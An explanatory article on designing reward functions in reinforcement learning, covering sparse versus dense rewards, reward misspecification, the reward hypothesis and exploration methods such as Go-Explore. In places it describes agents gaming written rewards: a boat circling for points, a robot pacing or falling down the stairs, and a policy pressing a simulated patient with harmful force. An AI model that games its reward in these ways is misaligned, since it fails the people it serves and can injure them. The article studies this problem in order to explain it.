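# Hand-written and sparse reward functions in reinforcement learning: why they are hard to get right and how they depart from what people want

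## What a reward function is, and why someone has to write it

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. Engineers have used these methods to train programs to play board games and video games, to control robots, and more recently to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each time, somebody first had to decide what would earn reward. Often that person writes the rule by hand, in a few lines of code. Such a rule can fail because the program learns nothing from it, or because the program learns to do exactly what the rule rewards and that isn't what anyone wanted.

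### A robot in a corridor

A robot in a corridor of five squares illustrates most of the basic terms. Square 1 is the top of a staircase, square 5 holds a charging dock, and the robot starts on square 2. The robot is the agent, which makes the decisions. Its state is the square it stands on, and in each state it has two actions, a step left or a step right. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot docks or falls down the stairs. The owner wants the robot to dock, so the reward function gives 1 for the step that reaches the dock and 0 for every other step, including the one onto the stairs.

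A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Comparing policies takes a single number for a whole episode, and that number is the return, the sum of the rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ for the second, and so on.

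The policy "always step right" docks on the third step, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. A policy that chooses left or right by a fair coin toss at every step has a return that varies between episodes, so we judge it by its expected return, the average over many episodes. Let $V_2$, $V_3$ and $V_4$ be the expected returns from squares 2, 3 and 4. From square 4, half the tosses dock the robot at once and half send it back to square 3, so $V_4 = 0.5 + 0.45\,V_3$. Similarly, $V_3 = 0.45\,(V_2 + V_4)$, and $V_2 = 0.45\,V_3$ because the stairs contribute nothing. Solving these gives $V_2 \approx 0.17$. This is lower than 0.81 partly because the robot falls down the stairs in three episodes out of four, and partly because wandering delays the reward when it does reach the dock. No policy does better than 0.81 from square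 2, so "always step right" is an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return.

The discount factor is a design choice too. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, works through a five-square world much like this one. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the reward gives guidance only on square 4. At $\gamma = 1$ a robot that paces between squares 2 and 3 a hundred times before docking has the same return as one that goes straight to the dock. Values in between favour speed, but only slightly when they are close to 1. In Murphy's figures for $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 for an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and to 0.84 for one that takes 17.

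### Where the number comes from

A robot's camera delivers pixels and its joints deliver angles, but nothing in a real corridor emits a 1 when the robot docks. Somebody has to fit a sensor, or write a line of code, that turns contact with the dock into a number. Textbook diagrams show the reward arriving from the environment alongside the agent's observations, which is convenient for the mathematics but slightly misleading about the world. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward Machines* that "someone must program those reward functions", even for an agent that acts in the real world.

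The learning algorithm cannot supply the reward function. It takes one as input, much as route-planning software takes a destination, and searches for policies with a high return. Given a different reward function, the same algorithm will search for a different policy, and it cannot detect whether the change was a mistake.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a designer has preferences and gives a separate learning agent a signal meant to reflect them. The designer may observe more than the agent does, so the reward can depend on things the agent cannot sense. The hypothesis in the title is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if the right reward exists, someone training a robot usually has the more immediate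 problem of finding it.

The reward usually comes from an existing score, the result of a contest, or a formula that an engineer makes up.

Atari games are the standard example of a task with an existing score that can serve as the reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on seven of them. The network received the screen images, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the set of possible actions. The reward at each step was the change in the game's score. The network outperformed all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, the researchers changed every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 during training, which let them use the same learning settings for all the games. They noted that this left the agent unable to tell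 a large reward from a small one.

A ready-made score can also be hard to learn from. According to *HackAtari* (2024), which presents modified versions of Atari games, Skiing is hard to learn because the agent receives the player's time and the penalties for missed gates as one combined figure after the episode ends. A score also doesn't always match the goal of the game. In a well-known boat race example, the agent circled for bonus points and never finished.

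In a game with fixed rules, the result can serve as the reward. A program learning Go can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The rules determine who has won, a short program can apply them, and the players are trying to win, so the reward is unlikely to differ much from the goal. The drawback is that a game can last a couple of hundred moves, and the program has only one number, given at the end, from which to learn which moves were good.

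Walking has neither a score nor a winner, so an engineer writes a formula. The one in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged body in a widely used library of test tasks, is at its default settings

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the walker is still upright, meaning that its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 units high and tilts by no more than one radian. The fraction is forward speed. The last term penalizes effort, where $a$ lists the torques on the six joints, each between −1 and 1, and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares.

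Effort hardly affects the reward, because six torques of at most 1 give a penalty of at most 0.006 per step, while moving forward at one metre per second adds 1. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. A walker that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000 before discounting, half of what it would get for walking at one metre per second. No term covers gait, so a hop and a stride at the same speed and effort get the same reward. Before version 5, the environment gave the bonus on every step, even when the walker was no longer up. Since a fall ends the episode by default, the error added only one undeserved bonus per fall, but it remained in a standard benchmark through several releases.

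### Hard to learn from, or wrong

The walker's reward is dense, meaning that it changes at almost every step and so gives the agent frequent feedback on whether it is doing better. The rewards for Go and for docking in the corridor are sparse. Each stays at zero or some other constant at almost every step and changes only on rare events such as success.

Density describes how often a reward carries information, and other terms describe whether that information is right. The true objective is what the designer or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is a written reward that stands in for the true objective and matches it only in part, as the walker formula stands in for walking well. The mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective is called reward misspecification. When an agent earns a high written reward while doing badly by the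 true objective, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

An agent must be able to learn from a written reward in the time available, and a policy that maximises the reward must be one that people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats the conflict between these two demands as a central difficulty of the field. Rewards that are easy to optimise may be poorly aligned with the designer's intent, while a faithful reward, such as a flag that switches on when a robot completes its task, can be too sparse to learn from. Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) similarly describes an all-or-nothing reward for completion as the easiest to specify but often impossible to learn from in a practical amount of time. Extra rewards for subgoals, a form of reward shaping, give the agent more to learn from but often change which policy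 is optimal.

Sparse and dense rewards can each match what the owner wants or depart from it. Murphy treats the two defects separately, and four reward functions that an owner might plausibly write for the corridor show why. All four use $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start on square 2.

| Reward for each move | Kind | Best policy | Its return | Return for going straight to the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
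| 1 for docking, otherwise 0 | sparse | straight to the dock | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| −1 for every move | sparse | one step left, onto the stairs | −1 | −2.71 |
| 1 for a step right, 0 for a step left | dense | go to square 4, then pace between 3 and 4 for ever | 5.74 | 2.71 |
| minus the number of squares still to go | dense | straight to the dock | −2.9 | −2.9 |

A penalty of −1 per move, meant to hurry the robot along, makes the stairs the best destination because falling ends the penalties. Rewarding steps to the right, meant as encouragement, produces a robot that never docks, because docking would end the rewards. The distance penalty works, but by a small margin. If the corridor were one square longer, the stairs would again score higher, at −5 against −5.61 for the dock. Whether a reward function is correct therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula, so testing it in one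 corridor doesn't show that it will work in another.

A reward function can become harder to learn from while still correctly describing what the owner wants. If we lengthen the corridor to 101 squares and keep the simple reward for docking, "always step right" is still optimal. But an untrained agent that starts next to the stairs and chooses each step by coin toss now reaches the dock in only one episode out of a hundred. In the other 99, every reward is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

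When a reward is too sparse, the return stays flat and the designer can see that training has failed. But the return may climb well even when the reward is misspecified, and then someone has to look at the behaviour to notice the problem.

The two demands do not always conflict. Many reward functions share the same optimal behaviour and differ only in how fast an agent learns from them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) proposes an algorithm that searches for ones that speed up learning. It favours rewards that make the best action stand out from the others and that require less looking ahead, and agents learned faster with these rewards in small test worlds. The method is designed to induce a known target behaviour, so it is less help to a designer who cannot yet say what good behaviour would be in each state.

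### Which wishes, and whose

People who discuss misspecified rewards often say that they depart from "human values". That phrase has a wide range of meanings, and sometimes refers to little more than a user's expectations about one task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of a robot that delivers coffee to an office in a building with decorations that break if the robot steps on them. Their reward function gives 1 for a delivery with every decoration intact, and nothing if one breaks. The person who writes the reward function has to include the decorations, even though nobody would think to mention them when sending a colleague for coffee.

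Physical harm to the user is a more serious omission of the same kind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested methods in which a language model writes the reward function, and one task was to scratch an itch for a simulated patient. The paper reports a policy that scored well on the benchmark's own reward for the task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

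Harms to people who never asked for the task are further removed from the task itself, as are social norms such as privacy or waiting one's turn, which hold across tasks and which few people write down. As with any other consideration, if the reward function omits them, they add nothing to the return, however much people care about them, and an optimal policy will sacrifice them for any gain in what the function does count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, which Murphy retells, is an extreme example. An agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory, because the user left out constraints such as not killing people. This is an argument about an optimiser with no practical limits, and it is not based on an experiment. Experiments in games and simulated control mostly concern whether the agent did the task and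 did it roughly as its user expected, so they are better evidence about broken decorations than about broken norms.

Formal accounts usually assume that the designer's preferences are the ones that matter. But the designer of a care robot is not the patient, so a reward function could match everything the designer had in mind and still be wrong for the patient.

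## Writing down what counts as success

A person who writes a reward function has to turn a wish, such as "drive me home safely", into something a program can compute. Driving is a useful example because most people have opinions about what makes a good drive, but few have had to put them into numbers.

### What makes a good drive

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists attributes that a reward for a self-driving car might need to measure, including progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the route all have a stake in how the car drives. How much weight each group's interests deserve may vary between regions,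 or even between trips by the same car, so a single formula may not be right for every trip.

Each attribute needs a definition, and obvious definitions can miss differences that matter to passengers. For example, progress could be defined as the share of the route that the car has covered. If one car always stops exactly halfway, and another completes half its trips and never starts the rest, both average 0.5. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes. How much a passenger loses by stopping short also depends on the errand. Someone on the way to a drug store may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

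A designer could measure obedience to the law by counting the penalties for breaking it, but these take different forms, including fines, hours lost in court and time in prison. Comfort is even harder to measure. A driver who brakes late may be safe but still frighten a passenger, who can't tell at first whether the driver has noticed the obstacle. Surveys would pick up some of this, but people's reports are biased and a survey after every ride would be a nuisance. Counting how many passengers come back might work better.

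Even when each attribute is well defined, the agent compares policies by a single number, so the designer has to combine the attributes. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the weights determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another, even if the designer never considered that tradeoff. For example, if a reward function subtracts 1 for each minute of travel and 100 for each collision, then, without discounting, a policy that saves 101 minutes but has one more collision gets the higher return.

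Knox and colleagues suggest making the trade-offs explicit by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which values a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour, saving five minutes is worth $2.50, so a route that saves five minutes is worth taking only if it adds less than about one chance in 4.6 million of killing somebody. A car that sometimes takes a faster and slightly riskier road makes this kind of trade-off implicitly, though some people will find the explicit calculation distasteful.

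An attribute that the formula leaves out has a weight of zero, like the decorations in the coffee robot's office. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work on AI safety, write that leaving it out "implicitly expresses indifference". A designer who omits comfort because nobody knows how to weigh it has therefore still set its weight to zero, a choice the designer usually would not defend.

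### A flag for success

With so many choices to make, designers often resort to a reward of 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. For driving, success might mean reaching the destination without a collision. This reward requires no weights, and people can usually agree on whether a given trip succeeded.

It also follows textbook advice. Knox and colleagues report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard artificial intelligence textbook and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook give almost the same rule, that rewards should specify what you want the agent to achieve rather than how you think it should do it. Sutton and Barto add that hints about method belong in the agent's starting policy or initial value estimates. Penalizing a self-driving car for changing lanes, for instance, builds a guess about method into the reward, and it discourages the car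 from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

A flag also leaves fewer loopholes, because it offers no partial credit for an agent to collect repeatedly, as the corridor robot could when it earned reward for every step to the right. But an agent can still earn the 1 without doing the task if the condition is badly worded or a sensor is faulty.

The drawback of a success flag is that all successes count the same, and so do all failures. A car that kills a pedestrian gets 0, as does a car that never leaves the garage. A policy that arrives on 99% of trips and hits somebody on the other 1% has a higher expected return than one that arrives on 98% and stays parked on the other 2%. The flag treats a collision and a cancelled trip as equally bad, even if the designer chose it to avoid weighing one against the other.

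The Go program AlphaGo had a reward of this kind, the +1 for a win and −1 for a loss described earlier. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network to imitate expert players and then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position, and AlphaGo used these predictions when searching for a move. Neither the reward nor the predictions depend on the margin of victory. A move that wins 99% of the time by half a point therefore has a higher expected return (0.98) than one that wins 98% of the time by twenty points (0.96). When several moves are nearly certain to win, the reward doesn't favor the one that gains more points.

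Some of AlphaGo's moves looked slack to observers who expected a strong player to widen its lead. Andy Okun, reporting from the 2017 Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, describes professionals discussing its tendency to play slowly when ahead, after it let the Chinese champion Ke Jie come within half a point. They thought this might also distort comparisons between versions of the program. A version that starts with a three-stone advantage may give its opponent many chances to catch up, so a three-stone gap between programs may not reflect the same difference in strength as it would between people.

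AlphaGo played more strangely when it was losing. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post by a Go programmer, discusses the game that AlphaGo lost to the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Once its chance of winning fell, AlphaGo made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost it points. This reward is −1 for any defeat, whatever the margin, so losing more points in a lost game does not change the return.

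It would be a stretch to call any of this reward misspecification, because the aim of Go is to win, by any margin. Spectators wanted something the rules don't require. In driving, by contrast, much of what people care about happens on the way to the destination.

### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a procedure to help people without technical training turn a task description into a weighted sum. The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters, then repeats the question until the answers are things worth having for their own sake. In the paper's driving example, the designer wants to avoid traffic and construction to save time, avoid tolls and choose fuel-efficient routes to save money, and drive safely and smoothly to reduce collisions and discomfort.

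Next, the designer finds something measurable for each fundamental objective, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable. Time becomes trip duration in seconds, and money becomes trip cost in dollars. They suggest a passenger satisfaction score for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions. Peak acceleration is only a proxy for collisions, since a car that brakes hard to miss a cyclist might record a higher peak than one that hits the cyclist without braking. Shi and Knox recognise that agents can game such measures, and recommend using several at once, so that scoring well on all of them requires achieving something close to the real objective.

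This usually produces more variables than the designer wants to measure, and some of them overlap. The designer therefore draws a graph of which variables cause which, and scores each variable by how hard it is to measure. A variable is covered if the designer measures it, or if all its direct causes are covered. If fuel and tolls are the only causes of trip cost, the designer can measure either the total or both causes, whichever is easier. An algorithm finds the set with the lowest total score that covers everything required. The method relies on the designer knowing the causal graph, which seems optimistic for something like passenger comfort.

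Finally, somebody answers questions about pairs of imaginary trips, and the answers determine the weights. Suppose one trip takes 20 minutes and costs $9, and another takes 25 minutes and costs $6. A person who prefers the first values five minutes at more than $3, which rules out every set of weights that values five minutes at less. Each question splits the remaining sets of weights near the middle. For $n$ variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $R$ is the size of the initial range of weights and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept.

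Shi and Knox prove that the selection algorithm finds the minimum-cost set, and they take the bound on questions from existing work on optimisation. They report no experiments with people answering the questions or with agents trained on the resulting rewards, so it remains open whether non-experts would get better rewards this way than by trial and error. One reason for doubt is that the method treats every answer as exact. Each question cuts through the middle of the remaining region, so either answer leaves some weights and the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this consistency as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer can rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. The method also assumes that all answers come from a single source, which leaves open how to combine a passenger's answers with a pedestrian's.

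### Can a reward express any goal?

Finding the right reward is hard, and researchers disagree about whether one always exists. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, one exists for every goal. People sometimes confuse this hypothesis with a bolder claim that Sutton later made with three colleagues at DeepMind.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well in a world like ours, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and build a corporation. They list "playing safe when ahead", the habit that looked slack in Wuzhen, among the abilities that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero gained from its win-or-loss reward.

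If this claim about where abilities come from is right, many different rewards lead to similar abilities, so an agent's intelligence is little evidence that its reward was a good one. For example, the pebble collector could understand people very well and still have no goal except collecting pebbles.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the pebble collector is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser. They also argue that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate reward for each objective, instead of a single number, because a weighted sum can't reach every sensible compromise. Suppose one driving style scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a compromise scores 4 for each. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5,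 so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a weaker one against single-number rewards in general. A single reward given at the end of the trip, equal to the lower of the two scores, would select the compromise. A car that chose between the two extremes by coin toss would average 5 on each measure, so the compromise is preferable only if people want every trip to be tolerable. Strict priorities are a harder case, because no single number can represent the ordering if any gain in safety, however small, must outrank any saving of time and both vary continuously.

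An agent with a vector reward still has to trade objectives off to choose an action, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that the vector keeps the trade-off visible and adjustable after training. They doubt that people can specify rewards correctly "in one go", partly because people disagree about ethics and their priorities change. The engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, so others should be able to inspect and revise the trade-offs. This argument applies whether or not a perfect single-number reward exists.

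The reward hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is one fixed policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action expresses that goal. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the designer would accept any of several policies. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). In one small example with two states and two actions, the task is to take a different action in each state.

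To see why it fails, picture a robot that moves back and forth between a left room and a right room and lights a red or a blue lamp on each visit. Its owner doesn't mind which colour goes where, as long as the rooms differ. Let the reward in the left room be $a$ for red and $b$ for blue, and in the right room $c$ for red and $d$ for blue. If the robot starts on the left, the returns over the first two steps are:

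| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | $a + \gamma d$ |
| blue | red | yes | $b + \gamma c$ |
| red | red | no | $a + \gamma c$ |
| blue | blue | no | $b + \gamma d$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ works. The same is true of a longer run, which repeats the same two steps and so multiplies all four returns by the same factor. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or how the actions lead from one state to another, doesn't help either.

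*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general rule for when this happens. A Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the designer could list the acceptable actions for each state without referring to what the agent does in other states. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is too.

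Some human norms have the same structure as these examples. Driving on either the left or the right is fine, provided the choice is the same on every street. Treating like cases alike allows granting two similar requests or refusing both, but not granting only one. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want, so this share is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

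The lamp task becomes easy to specify once the reward can depend on the past, because it can give 1 whenever the lamp differs in colour from the previous one. So the result has more to do with memory than with any gap between numbers and values. But using memory makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that, given an exact model of the environment, finds a Markov reward for a task if one exists and reports failure otherwise. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

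In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markov reward matching these preferences exists if and only if five axioms hold. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
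|---|---|---|
| Completeness | for any two prospects, a preference or indifference | no verdict between a route that is fairer to residents and one that is safer for cyclists |
| Transitivity | no cycles | route A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Independence | mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves the preference unchanged | a cap on the probability of a collision |
| Continuity | some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | refusing any added risk of death, however small, to save time |
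| Temporal γ-indifference | putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | different lamps in the two rooms |

The first four axioms guarantee a number for each complete history, and the fifth allows that number to be built up step by step. If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, and $t \cdot h$ is the same history with a step $t$ put before it, then

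$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may vary from step to step. An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows, but can't reverse it. In the lamp task, red on the left makes blue better on the right, and blue on the left makes red better, which is a reversal.

The cap on collisions matters more in practice, because many safety rules take that form. Suppose a car may run at most one chance in a million of a collision. Driving slowly carries no risk and driving fast carries two in a million, so slow is better. If a coin toss decides whether the car goes out at all, driving fast brings the overall risk to exactly one in a million, which is within the cap, so fast becomes better. Mixing in the same chance of staying at home has reversed the preference. A designer who wants a hard cap therefore has to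 impose it separately or replace it with a penalty, which again lets other gains make up for collisions.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". That is fair if "settled" means that we know the conditions under which it holds, not that human values meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can't express a goal that includes incomparable or incommensurable values, as justice and mercy may be for some people. A group of stakeholders can also break an axiom that every member satisfies, since majority votes sometimes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

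Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices depart from the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can choose inconsistently and still have a consistent goal. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it assumes that the consistent goal exists. Given preferences that satisfy all five axioms, their algorithm can construct the reward efficiently. For driving, Knox and colleagues are confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but they leave open exactly what to measure.

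## Rewarding only success, and what it costs in learning

An agent rewarded only for success acts at random until it first succeeds, because until then every return is zero and it can't tell better actions from worse ones. The amount of training it needs therefore depends first of all on how long that first success takes.

In the corridor of 101 squares, the wait of about a hundred episodes is long but manageable, because the agent can undo most wrong steps with a single step back. The wait is far longer when one mistake ends the attempt.

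### One right step at a time

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, use a toy task called the blind cliff walk to show how fast training time grows as the number of steps to a reward increases. The agent has to pass through $N$ states in a row. In each state, one of its two actions moves it to the next state and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. It earns a reward only for reaching the end. The walk is blind because learning the right action in one state doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

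An agent that chooses at random gets all $N$ choices right with probability $(1/2)^N$, so it needs about $2^N$ attempts to earn its first reward. That is about a thousand attempts for $N = 10$, a million for $N = 20$ and a billion for $N = 30$. The agent falls after about two steps on average, so the million attempts for $N = 20$ take about 2.1 million steps. Each extra state doubles the number of attempts needed, so a computer a thousand times faster would add only ten states to the longest walk the agent could learn.

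The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has a similar structure. To earn the first reward, a key in the first room, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The probability of doing all this by chance is the product of the probabilities of the five parts. If each part succeeded one time in ten, all five would succeed one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

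The 2015 version of DQN, a network that Mnih and colleagues had earlier trained on seven Atari games, did well on many games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The game then became a standard test of exploration, in which an agent tries actions to learn what they lead to. Programs have since beaten the human record, so the game is now mostly of historical interest. The attempts to solve it are still useful to study because the methods that worked kept the same success condition and changed something else about training. Each method relies on a feature that some tasks lack.

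### Rewards for novelty

An agent that has found no reward can at least avoid repeating itself. The usual way to arrange this is to add a bonus for reaching states that the agent has seldom visited. A common form is

$$r' = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $r$ is the written reward, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit to a state earns $\beta$ and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. As the counts grow the bonus fades, and what remains is the original reward for success.

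Counting works well in small worlds, where it has strong theoretical guarantees. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) explains why it fails in large ones. An agent that learns from screen images visits only a tiny fraction of all possible screens, so the count for nearly every state is still zero at the end of training. These states all have the same bonus, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. Sasikumar instead estimates a count from a screen's features, so a new screen made up of familiar elements counts as largely familiar. Salimans and Chen list scores of 3,705.5 and 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge for two earlier methods of this general kind.

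Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the bonus without counting. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent sees. The predictions become accurate for the kinds of screen the agent has seen often and stay poor for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus.

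Novelty is a proxy for progress, but noise can provide novelty without any progress. Suppose one room contains a television showing static. A method that counts exact frames treats every frame of static as new, so the agent can collect the full bonus forever by standing in front of the screen. A bonus for failing to predict the next frame has the same weakness, because static is unpredictable. Random network distillation is less vulnerable because its predictor network only has to predict a fixed function of the current frame, though a steady supply of unfamiliar frames can still keep its error high for a long time.

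Using bonuses therefore assumes that new states tend to lie on the way to success. This is reasonable for a game in which the player advances by entering new rooms, but less plausible for a task such as threading a needle, where the thread misses the eye in most new states.

### Starting from the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen instead used a single recording of somebody completing the task. The agent starts its first episodes just before the end of the recording, where a single right action earns the reward. Each time it succeeds often enough, the program moves the starting point back a little, until the agent starts at the beginning. At each stage the agent has to discover only a short stretch, because it has already learned the rest.

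If the agent on the cliff walk remembers a right action after one success, then starting with $k$ states left, it wastes one step on average on a wrong choice and takes $k$ steps to reach the reward. Adding up $k + 1$ for every starting point gives $N(N+3)/2$ steps, which for $N = 20$ is 230 steps instead of 2.1 million. A real learner needs more than one success per action, but Salimans and Chen measured the same pattern with a standard algorithm. The training needed grew with the square of $N$ when episodes began from states in the demonstration, and exponentially when they began at the start of the walk.

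For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points. They describe themselves as novices and used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The program moved the agent's starting point earlier in the recording whenever at least 20% of its parallel copies of the game did as well as the recording from that point on. The reward was still the game's score, so the agent didn't have to imitate the recording. It finished with 74,500 points, partly by picking up extra diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known it would do.

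The policy was also fragile. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, a standard test of robustness, the average score fell to about 10,000. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which was too much computation for them to check whether a second run would give the same result.

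Besides the demonstration, the method needs a way to put the environment into any chosen state. A game emulator can do this by loading a saved file, but a physical robot can only get a cup halfway to the shelf by carrying it there.

### Finding the demonstration automatically

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) present Go-Explore, a method that keeps the saved states but does without the human player. They argue that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons. First, the agent loses track of promising places. Suppose two passages lead away from the start, and the agent explores the near half of the left one before wandering into the right one. When it comes back, the near half of the left passage no longer earns much of a bonus, so little draws the agent towards the unexplored far half. Second, the random actions the agent takes to explore also prevent it from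 getting back to distant places. If an agent has a 1% chance of acting at random at each step, it has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 delicate steps without a random action.

Go-Explore deals with both by storing the places it has reached and returning to them before it explores. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose a state from an archive of visited states, with a preference for promising ones.
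2. Return to that state, usually by restoring a saved copy of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, along with the actions that led to it. If the state is of a known kind but the route was better, replace the old entry.

The program treats screens that look the same at very low resolution as one kind of state, which keeps the archive small. The first phase produces lists of actions that each earned a high score once but may fail if anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best of these lists with a modified version of the restart method, adding randomness to the game so that the policy learns to cope with it.

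When actions were randomly repeated during testing, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen's method scored 10,000 under the same kind of test, and an average human player scores 4,753. Go-Explore also beat average human scores on all eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose because they were hard to explore or still unsolved, including Skiing, despite its delayed score. When Go-Explore sorted the states in its archive by room, position, level and keys held instead of by blurred images, its score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Episode length then limited the score, and without that limit one agent often passed 40 million.

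Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with two of the four shelves behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, trained for a billion frames without earning this reward. So did a version with count-based bonuses, even though it used the same state description as Go-Explore, received an extra reward for touching the object, and had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials.

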